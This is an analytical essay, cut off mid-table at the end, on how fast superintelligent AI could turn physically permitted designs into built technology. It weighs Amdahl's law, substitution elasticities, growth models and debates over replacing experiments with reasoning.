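# Whether superintelligent AI would close the gap between physically possible and built technology

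## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Known physics permits many machines that nobody has built, including factories that assemble products molecule by molecule, a vast fleet of solar collectors around the Sun, and computers thousands of times more efficient than today's. The gap is the difference between what physical law permits and what people have built and made to work. How fast engineers narrow it has always depended on how fast people can think, run tests and build things. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up the thinking. How much faster the gap would then close is a question of engineering and economics, and informed people disagree enormously about it.

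Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and works at the evaluation organisation METR, has given one of the boldest answers. Her statement appears in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), an essay from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. She describes a vast population of superhuman AI agents that would invent technologies, including their own successors, far faster than people could. She expects that "a year or two into this process" they would probably have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology".

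Epoch AI separates this argument into two claims. The first, which it considers quite plausible, is that AIs will improve very quickly once they can do all of AI research themselves. The second is that enough of these AIs could build the technologies in a couple of years. The second claim holds only if a shortage of very able workers is the main limit on technology now, which Epoch AI treats as an open question.

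In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Cotra described the range of opinion. Mainstream economists expect 2050 to bring somewhat better medicine and a few new gadgets. At the other extreme, some writers expect a sudden jump to extreme superintelligence that reshapes the physical world almost at once. Many futurists fall between these views, expecting technologies near their physical limits within decades, but only after intermediate stages. Cotra reported that the sceptics' main argument is that everything turns out harder and slower than planners think, even planners who have allowed for this. Defenders of fast change answer that AIs and robots able to make more AIs and robots could grow as fast as physical constraints allow, and that the 2% annual growth of rich economies is not a law of nature. Neither argument identifies which part of the work would cause the delay.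 Even if the sceptics are right, they still have to explain this and whether more intelligence would shorten that part.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. If "problem" included pouring concrete and waiting for test results, the definition would assume the answer to the question examined here. It is safer to grant the advantage for cognitive work only, and then ask whether it extends to building and testing. Genewein and colleagues do not assume that it does. They write that such a system would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would build nanobots or Dyson spheres.

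### From a permitted design to production at scale

"Closing the gap" covers at least five achievements, and a technology can stall at any of them. The table lists them in order, with the objections that apply to each.

| Step | What exists when it is complete | What might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| A design that physics allows | Calculations that find no conflict with known law | Mainly errors and omissions in the analysis |
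| A design known to work | Tests that settle the doubtful points | Limits of simulation; low experimental throughput, the number of informative physical tests that can run per unit of time; serial time, which steps that must follow one another take however many workers or machines there are |
| A first working unit | One machine that does the job | Tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners have not written down and perhaps cannot; the overruns and delays of a first-of-a-kind project, the first full-scale use of a design |
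| Cheap production | A factory with low unit costs | The learning curve, the fall in unit cost as cumulative production grows, which may require a great deal of production first |
| Production at vast scale | Enough units to change an economy or a solar system | Materials, energy, and the doubling time of the machines that make the machines |

The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who did most to develop this way of thinking, divides the work similarly. In *The Platform* he distinguishes design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, and argues that AI can accelerate every one. For production, he argues that AI could design specialised machinery that is faster and cheaper than any robot, and he cites an assembly machine that makes more than 300 million units of a single product a year and can do nothing else. But he uses "AI can" as shorthand for what AI can eventually do as it advances,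 so the scheme gives no rate for any stage.

Drexler's later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, adds that "bottlenecks that seem binding will often be broken". His methods are dividing large jobs into parts that suit AI, replacing whole processes and going around inflexible organisations. These work well against bureaucratic delay but help less when a material has to age for a year before anyone knows how it ages.

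Which steps take the most time also depends on the technology. Drexler's specialty is atomically precise manufacturing. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, he argues that its physical principles are straightforward but that it requires a long chain of developments, from protein engineering through several generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to set the pace. If he is right about the bottleneck, Cotra's timetable is much more plausible for that technology. Someone who thinks fabrication and testing cause most of the delay will reject the timetable even if they accept every claim about the AIs' intelligence.

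Charles Babbage's two engines illustrate both kinds of delay. He designed his Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator, in 1821. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a working section of 2,000 parts ran in 1832, but no complete engine existed until historians built one in 1991 and proved the design sound. Babbage's more ambitious Analytical Engine, a programmable computer in brass, was never built. Physics allowed the design, but in 1878 a committee of the British Association declined to recommend building it because its members could not tell whether practical problems would stop it from working or what it would cost.

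Freitas and Merkle draw a more hopeful lesson from the same episode. Electrical relays existed by the 1830s and were common in telegraphy by the 1850s, and Konrad Zuse's programmable computer of 1941 consisted largely of about 2,600 of them. They argue that the world could have had such a computer almost a century earlier if Babbage had considered a wider range of designs. But they are judging in hindsight, and they advocate designing molecular machines well before anyone can make them. A computer built from 1850s relays might also have failed in ways we don't know about. Still, the example is a fair one of a gap that better thinking alone might have narrowed, and superintelligent AI would presumably find many more such gaps.

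### Exploratory engineering and its record

Judgements about the first step rest mostly on a method that Drexler named exploratory engineering and set out in his 1991 essay "Exploring Future Technologies". The method uses known physics to work out which devices are possible, even though no one can make them yet. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, a design of this kind leads to an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering.

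An analyst using this method starts from mature, well-tested theory, adds generous design margins, and excludes anything that depends on a future discovery. Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, excludes wormholes because the physics is too new, and dramatically better weather forecasts because they would need new science. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes rules from Drexler's book *Nanosystems* that exclude any device needing materials stronger than those that accepted physical models describe. The method gives a lower bound on performance, because if a clumsy, conservative design would work on paper, a mature technology should do at least as well, whatever form it takes.

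Rockets are the standard example. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass at launch and m₁ the mass left when the fuel is gone. Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres per second, and ignoring air resistance and gravity during the burn, a rocket must weigh about 16 times as much at launch as when its fuel runs out. At half that exhaust speed, the ratio is about 270. Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen would work but gunpowder would not. Epoch AI notes that the first rocket reached space 41 years later.

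Nobody in 1903 could have built a spacecraft that could reach orbit. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) reproduces a passage in which Drexler explains that the early twentieth century lacked the metalworking and engineering experience for large aerospace vehicles, but that engineers could already estimate how strong and how heavy a well-made aluminium structure would be. Those estimates were enough for confidence that orbital flight was possible.

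The same equation also limits how fast chemical rockets can go. *Propellantless space exploration* (2025) calculates that burning the mass of the entire observable universe as chemical fuel to push a single proton would accelerate it to about 735 kilometres per second, or 0.2% of the speed of light. So no improvement to chemical rockets could produce the near-light-speed craft in Cotra's claim. Building one would first require developing another kind of propulsion.

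A second success was Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for three communication satellites, each holding a fixed position above the equator, that together would relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole globe. Epoch AI credits him with a lead of about 19 years. In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) add the example of physicist Richard Feynman, who argued in 1959 that known physics would let someone write an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin. In 2007, Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area.

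These examples were chosen because they succeeded, and Epoch AI acknowledges this about its own two, noting that a full list that included failures might look far worse. That list might include Gerard O'Neill's 1970s plan for colonies in orbit between the Earth and the Moon. Science History Institute's *A Future Without Limits* describes ideas firmly rooted in physics, with assembly guidelines and electromagnetic launchers to throw lunar material into space, and NASA and Stanford University held workshops on carrying them out. Half a century later, no colonies have been built. The calculations may well have been right, but the plan also depended on things outside orbital mechanics: a lunar base, better superconducting wire, NASA's long-term cost projections and lasting public support.

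Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, quotes Drexler's description of exploratory engineering as the "timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to the time-bound results of human action. Szabo says the aim is to show that something can happen, not that it will. He borrows the phrase "product desert" for the stretch between today's industry and the finished design, where perhaps nothing built along the way pays for itself. A sound design therefore doesn't show when it will be built, what it will cost or how to get there. The 41 and 19 years are how long people took, at human speed and with the funds and motives of their time. They don't measure how long development must take or how much time AI would have saved.

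### Whether, how soon, and for which technologies

The claim that superintelligent AI would close the gap is easiest to accept if it sets no deadline. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture, and in later work he calls roughly this end state technological maturity. Because the conjecture is conditional, it would still hold if a civilisation collapsed or stopped developing technology and so never reached that state.

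Bostrom also grants that the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with endless effort, or people might never develop a technology that was within reach. The conjecture also allows unlimited time, so it doesn't support any particular date, and someone could accept it while thinking Cotra's timing is wrong by a thousand years.

Her claim is about *how soon* the gap would close. Genewein and colleagues describe the difficulty as a race between two growth rates, that of AI's contribution to research and that of the effort each further advance in a field requires. A small difference between the rates decides the outcome in the long run but is hard to measure in the early years. The answer must also depend on *which technology* is meant, since the same AIs would help a field short of ideas and a field short of test facilities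 by very different amounts.

Epoch AI's complaint is based on that variation. It argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are, the "missing half" of its title. Estimates of economic growth don't measure that difficulty. Even if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, we could not infer from that figure whether the century included molecular nanotechnology. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which shows that physical things can multiply quickly but is weak evidence about factories.

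The remedy has three steps. First, an analyst picks one technology and defines it concretely, for instance a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward. Second, the analyst states assumptions about how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can replace any remote worker and runs on a single H100, a data-centre chip. Third, the analyst estimates how much time or what resources that workforce would need, and checks how the estimate changes with the assumptions. Epoch AI could name only one public example of such an analysis, Damon Binder's study of solar power in an economy with abundant robot labour.

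Epoch AI argues that people can assess what a superintelligence could build without modeling a mind far beyond their own, which may be impossible. If a billion AIs, each as good as the top human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed, but the analysis at least shows what the extra intelligence would have to accomplish.

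Three technologies make useful tests, because they are stuck at different steps.

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way to build products with machines that position individual molecules. It depends on mechanosynthesis, which forms chemical bonds by using a positioned tool to press a molecule against a chosen site. Nobody has yet built a machine that makes useful products this way.

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting a star. People already make solar collectors and put them in space, so the difficulty is mostly in making enough of them. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have worked through how to take a planet apart for the material.

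Computing close to physical limits means approaching the Landauer limit, the minimum energy a computer must dissipate to erase one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A huge industry improves computers every year, so AI would be speeding up a process that already works.

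## How much faster research goes when only the thinking speeds up

Suppose a team needs ten years to turn a design that physics allows into a working machine. The team spends nine of those years thinking, which includes reading, calculating, drawing and arguing about results, and a total of one year waiting for parts to arrive and tests to finish. If superintelligent AI does the same thinking 1,000 times faster, the nine years become a little over three days. The waiting still takes a year, so the whole project goes only about 9.9 times faster.

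Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in the 1960s that extra processors speed up a program less than one might hope. Let p be the share of the original time that goes on thinking, and s the factor by which thinking speeds up. The waiting takes 1 − p of the original time, as before, and the thinking now takes p / s. So the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

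In the example the bottom line is 0.1 + 0.0009. Infinitely fast thinking would remove the 0.0009 and bring the speed-up to exactly 10.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

For the team in the example, going from thinking 100 times faster to thinking 1,000 times faster adds only about 8% to the overall speed. Halving the waiting time at that point would nearly double the overall speed, because waiting, which took up a tenth of the original project, now takes up 99% of the shortened one.

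The calculation may overstate the speedup, because people often think while a test is running, and speeding up that thinking saves no time. It may also understate the speedup, because the law assumes that the team does the same jobs as before. A team whose thinking took almost no time would surely plan differently, for instance by putting a thousand times more thought into choosing each test so as to need fewer of them.

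### Trading thinking against equipment

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of the inputs. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is research output, K is equipment and experiments, L is thinking, and a is the weight on equipment. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to equipment, a team that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more thinking per unit of equipment.

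Take σ = 0.5 and equal weights. The exponents all become −1, and the formula reduces to

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If K and L both start at 1, output is 1. If equipment then stays fixed while thinking grows without limit, the term 0.5/L vanishes and output approaches 2, so unlimited thinking can at most double output. Amdahl's law gives the same limit for a project that is half thinking, because the law is the case σ = 0.5 with shares of time as the weights.

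Other elasticities give wildly different answers, still with equal weights and fixed equipment:

| Elasticity σ | Output with 1,000 times more thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

Faster thinking alone can raise research output only up to a ceiling if the elasticity of substitution between thinking and other research inputs is below 1, and without limit if it is 1 or above. Much of the dispute about superintelligent AI and technology is about this number. Two people can agree about how clever the AI will be and still disagree about whether research output doubles or rises 266-fold.

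How easily thinking can substitute for equipment is poorly known, even in a field with good records. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this for AI research, where the equipment is computing power. They examined how research computing per employee changed at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their first model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that thinking substitutes easily for computing. Their second model counted experiments near the size of the largest current AI systems instead of raw computing power, because bigger systems need bigger experiments. It gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

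The estimates are based on only 27 observations and on the assumption that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training its models, which comes from one reported figure for OpenAI in 2024. So they can't settle the question, and the disagreement between the two models is more informative than either number. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also find the evidence mixed. They write that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, though researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones in some cases.

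### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have put numbers on the optimistic case. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask how much research effort would have to grow for a hundred years of technological progress, at the recent pace, to fit into ten. Their model is

g = α S^λ A^(−β)

where g is the yearly growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. They set it at 0.75, so doubling the effort raises the rate of progress by 68%. The exponent β stands for ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances, and they set it at 2.4.

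The values of λ and β both come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that research effort grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015 while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant, which implies that each advance took more effort than the last. Bloom's team assumed the value of λ, and their estimate of β depends on it. If researchers never duplicated work, β would be 3.1.

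In the model, when research effort grows at 4% a year, technological growth settles at 0.75/2.4 × 4%, or 1.25% a year. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require ten times that rate, or 12.5% a year.

1. To raise the rate of progress tenfold at once, research effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), about 21.5.
2. Ideas now become harder to find ten times as fast, so effort must grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to hold the new pace. Over ten years that is a further factor of about 29.
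3. Multiplying the two gives about 620.

A sudden jump is unrealistic. If effort grows smoothly instead, it has to double every year, which comes to about 1,000-fold over the decade.

So far the model has counted only cognitive work. To allow for experiments and capital, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into cognitive work C and physical inputs P, combined as C^0.7 × P^0.3. The 0.7 is roughly the share of American research spending that goes to labour. If P stays fixed, the initial jump in cognitive work has to be about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and later yearly growth about 57% instead of 40%. Together these require cognitive work to grow about 7,400-fold, roughly twelve times the earlier 620. MacAskill and Moorhouse round the correction to ten and arrive at 10,000.

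They expect the supply of AI research effort to exceed this easily. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year for a decade after AI matches human researchers, which multiplies it by about ten million. (They once give ten billion for what appears to be the same scenario, but their growth rates imply ten million.) Even the lower figure is a thousand times more than the model requires, and they conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

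The formula C^0.7 × P^0.3 is the weak point. It is Cobb-Douglas, which sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, to 1, the lowest value at which more thinking can raise research effort without limit. If σ is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, unlimited thinking multiplies effective research effort by at most 1/0.3, or 3.3, and the decade brings about 18 years' worth of progress. At σ = 0.8, it brings about 83 years' worth. The thousandfold surplus of AI effort can't raise these figures, because they already assume an infinite amount of it. Only more physical inputs would raise them. MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect those inputs to grow, since people could move into running experiments under AI direction, and robots could follow. The speed of research therefore depends partly on how fast the stock of machines can grow.

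MacAskill and Moorhouse give other reasons to think physical limits won't slow research too much. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour designing experiments and analysing the results. It could also reanalyse existing data and replace some tests with simulations. They also point out that a century of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply it even if particle physics and medicine made no progress.

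That last argument may well be right about the average, but it doesn't show how far any particular technology would advance, because difficulty varies a lot by industry. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, derive a ratio of λ to β of about 5 for semiconductors, assuming chip research got no help from other industries, compared with about one third for the whole economy. With a higher ratio, the same growth in research effort produces more progress.

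#### Too many researchers at once

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, has a different objection to these models. In all of them, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. In an interview with Epoch AI, he said this can't be right and gave the example of an assembly line. Engineers brought in to improve the line will speed it up, and more engineers will speed it up faster, but there is a limit to how much even an infinite number could improve it in five minutes.

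Trammell and Korinek model a rate of progress that depends on the number of researchers but never exceeds some maximum, perhaps because some experiments have to follow one another. Automating research would then bring the economy to that maximum sooner but not raise it further. Historical data can't easily rule this out. Bloom's team could estimate only the ratio of λ (how well researchers can work in parallel) to β (how quickly ideas get harder to find), so their data are consistent with both being high or both being low.

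MacAskill and Moorhouse tried a variant that Trammell suggested, in which progress rises with the logarithm of research effort and ideas don't get harder to find. Multiplying research effort by ten million then raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That is still slightly more than a tenfold increase, but they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas do get harder to find. A model with a strict ceiling could weaken their case further.

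However, Trammell thinks the standard model could mislead in either direction, which seems fair. Human brains exchange information slowly, and a person working on a small piece of a large project understands little of the rest. Some of the penalty for adding researchers presumably comes from that. AI systems could grow into larger, better connected minds instead of larger crowds, so the ceiling might rise. Experiments that have to run one after another would still take time in either case.

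### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reaches a similar speed-up without a growth model. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. For example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, and more pilots don't help once the planes run out. He proposes likewise asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period.

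He lists five things that might limit research. The outside world moves at its own speed, so cells take time to grow, and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts. Physical law sets limits that nobody can get around.

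Amodei adds that these limits loosen with time. An AI that can't speed up an animal experiment might invent a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish, and one that lacks data might design an instrument to collect it. In production-function terms, the elasticity is low over a month and higher over a decade, so an estimate from short-run behaviour could be too low for the long run.

He predicts that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argues that most progress follows from a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that give biologists new ways to measure or alter living things. He thinks more talent could increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the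 bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Successful projects have often been cheap, and many don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

This is decent evidence that biology has been short of good ideas. It is weaker evidence about what happens after a tenfold increase, because the examples all come from a world in which laboratories were not flooded with new ideas to test. Amodei also picked discoveries that worked. A list of clever ideas that failed in the laboratory might make talent alone look less effective.

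He is also "very skeptical" that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, yet open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. A thousand years of progress in ten is the same average rate as 100 years in one, and a thousand in five is twice as fast. So he objects to the short deadline, not the average rate. Building equipment and running experiments takes a certain amount of time, and scientists must repeat this cycle some minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. Many cycles can run in parallel, but the first results can't arrive before the first few cycles end. On this view, superintelligent AI might produce disappointingly little in the first year but an enormous amount within ten.

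One reply is that Amodei assumes too low a limit on the AI's ability. He has in mind millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe might be more capable still, so his estimate is not an upper limit. But under Amdahl's law, extra thinking speed alone would add little, because the experiments would still take as long. The reply works only if a better mind needs fewer rounds of experiments because it can work out from theory or old data what others would have to test. Cutting five year-long rounds to two would save three years, while making the thinking between rounds instant would still leave five years of experiments.

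### Organisations as the slow part

Amodei treats human institutions as one limit among several. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but they object that people who take its potential seriously tend to ignore what happens downstream, while those who study the downstream obstacles tend to treat them as permanent.

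Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts claim that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics that trials cause the delay, but they think the analysis should start there, by asking what prevents researchers from testing drugs on computers or how regulators might work differently.

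They cite the prediction that a century of progress will be compressed into a few years as typical of technological determinism, and link to Amodei's essay. That is a little unfair to Amodei, whose list of constraints includes legal requirements, habits and the behaviour of governments. The real disagreement is about how much these constraints can be loosened. Regulators approved messenger RNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, far faster than usual, and Amodei thinks about two months would have been possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American drug regulator held a key meeting almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice. Regulators can evidently move much faster when the stakes are high, but even then some of the delay had nothing to do with science.

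Organisational change probably matters most for the later steps, cheap production and production at vast scale, because these require sites, permits, suppliers and customers. A company with its own laboratory can build a first working unit without first changing other institutions, such as hospitals. Kapoor and colleagues are also announcing a new research organisation, and they state their position on institutions more than they argue for it. Their claim is plausible for the spread of technology, but it doesn't by itself imply that the first molecular assembler or solar collector factory would be slow to arrive.

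### Mathematics and software flaws in 2026

The year 2026 offers a rough test of the model. In mathematics, p is close to 1 because a proof needs no laboratory, and AI solved famous mathematical problems that year. OpenAI's models, for example, proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and that by the next day it existed in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The work had no slow step because both the thinking and the testing ran on computers.

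Security flaws in software have become much easier to find, but fixes have not kept up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on one academic test, language models went from finding under 20% of flaws at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to find flaws in important programs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that after seven months the project had led to only 217 fixes, despite thousands of reported flaws. That count comes from the security company VulnCheck, whose *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the total number of findings at 37,966. Almost 12,000 of those were added since September, a period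 with only 15 more fixes.

One fix per 175 flaws is an unreliable measure of how often programmers fix them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads the figures. The public record covers only open-source software, so it omits any repairs that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners made to their own products without announcing them. Most of the findings were also not yet ready for anyone to fix. By early October Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate flaws, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000, and the company named human checking as its bottleneck. Some reports were also not worth fixing. The project behind curl, a program for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities.

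Even with those corrections, the episode fits Amdahl's law well. One stage sped up enormously, the next ran at human speed, and work piled up between them. But the slow stage was reading, judging and changing code, which is also cognitive work. Superintelligent AI could presumably do most of it, if the people responsible for the software trusted it to. So the backlog is better evidence for Kapoor and colleagues' view about organisations than for any view about laboratories.

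Neither case involves a furnace, a cell culture or a prototype that has to run for a year. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI could soon speed up its own improvement dramatically. But they accept that even generally superhuman AI might not do much to accelerate technologies that require such physical work, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory compliance all take time.

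## How far reasoning and simulation can replace experiments

If waiting for experiments takes up most of a sped-up project, the best way to go faster is to need fewer of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think superintelligent AI could do without a great many experiments. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that even a very intelligent civilization must sometimes wait for results, but argue that more thinking can often make up for less testing.

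A superintelligent AI may find the answer to a question in existing data, without a new experiment. It may also find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or combine several experiments into one and untangle the complicated results. It may replace one slow, careful test with many quick, unreliable ones run at once. Or it may skip the test and build a device that functions under any of its ten best guesses about how the world works.

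Repeating an unreliable test can make the result much more reliable. If a test gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, running it nine times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 2%. This assumes the errors are independent. If a drug acts differently on cells in a dish than in a patient, repeating the test on more dishes of cells won't correct for that difference.

### Relativity, satellites and space probes

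Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers first tested it on new data in 1919, when they photographed stars during a solar eclipse and found that the Sun bent the starlight as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the wait delayed no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. They think scientists insist on new observations mainly because people fool themselves with old ones.

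They put the wait at eight years, but Einstein finished the theory in late 1915, less than four years before the 1919 eclipse. Eight years before the eclipse, in 1911, an earlier version of his reasoning gave half the correct bending of light. He corrected the figure through more theoretical work, before anyone had measured the effect, which supports their argument. But anyone who had built a device using the 1911 figure would have designed it for half the actual bending.

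The evidence from Mercury's orbit also came from measurement. Astronomers needed many decades of careful observation to establish the discrepancy, which is about 43 arcseconds per century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Einstein didn't have to wait for a new experiment because astronomers had already made these observations.

As an example of a device that works whichever theory is true, they write that GPS satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The story seems to come from a test satellite launched in 1977, which had an atomic clock and a relativity correction that engineers could switch on. They ran the clock uncorrected for about 20 days, found that it gained time almost exactly as relativity predicted, and then switched the correction on. The switch let them launch before everyone agreed, but they still made the measurement. This case was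 also easy because there were only two possibilities, and a switch could cover both. A device that has to work under ten hypotheses is harder to build, and it may still fail if none of them is true.

Space probes are a better example than software of how far reasoning can replace experiments. Programmers experiment constantly because software is easy to change, whereas the builders of a probe put enormous effort into getting it right before launch. They also give it general-purpose instruments so that they can run experiments they think of later. Still, they test the craft extensively on the ground, using vibration tables and vacuum chambers, and prefer parts that have flown before. Probes therefore show that careful people can make a complicated machine work on its first real use, but they are weaker evidence about machines whose parts are all new.

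Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its final two years and finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule. Better methods and equipment sped up the work, so it is an example of faster testing rather than of doing without tests.

### When the data fit several hypotheses

Yudkowsky made a bolder version of the argument in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, people much cleverer than today's receive a series of images from another universe. They have ten years to think about each image, and they work out much of that universe's physics from only a few. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its dominant hypothesis.

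In a 2023 reply, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argued that two apples falling side by side look like evidence against the idea that masses attract, because they accelerate at the same rate and don't visibly approach each other. If each apple weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, their gravity alone would move each one by about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that, apparently through an arithmetic slip.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple's gravity does. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, but he needed a very heavy ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

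The webcam pictures also fit other explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. titotal had in fact illustrated the post with computer graphics, made with code that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

Bayes' rule shows why cleverness doesn't help here. For two hypotheses A and B, and data D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

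The odds of hypothesis A against hypothesis B after seeing the data equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the probability A gave the data to the probability B gave it. If both predicted the data equally well, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A better reasoner can set more sensible starting odds and may think of another observation for which A and B predict different results, but someone then has to make that observation.

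Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky claimed that the AI would *think of* relativity, while titotal denies that it would have grounds to *believe* it. Both could be right. The equations of relativity are short, so a mind that went through every simple theory would presumably consider it, but an engineer would also need grounds for choosing it over the others. titotal concedes that no real AI would be limited to two frames.

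### Counting the tests

Suppose theory has narrowed a design down to a million candidates, all equally likely to be the only one that works. A yes-or-no test can at best halve the list, so it takes about 20 tests to find the right design, since 2²⁰ is about a million. No reasoner can expect to do better with yes-or-no tests if the candidates really are equally likely given everything known. Yudkowsky accepts that one bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

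Twenty tests is not many, which is good news for his side. But few tests are that informative. If the chance of a "yes" is p, a reliable test gives on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This equals 1 when p is one half and falls towards zero as the result becomes easier to guess.

| Kind of test | Bits per test | Tests needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement with 1,000 equally likely results | 10 | 2 |
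| Yes or no, equally likely | 1 | 20 |
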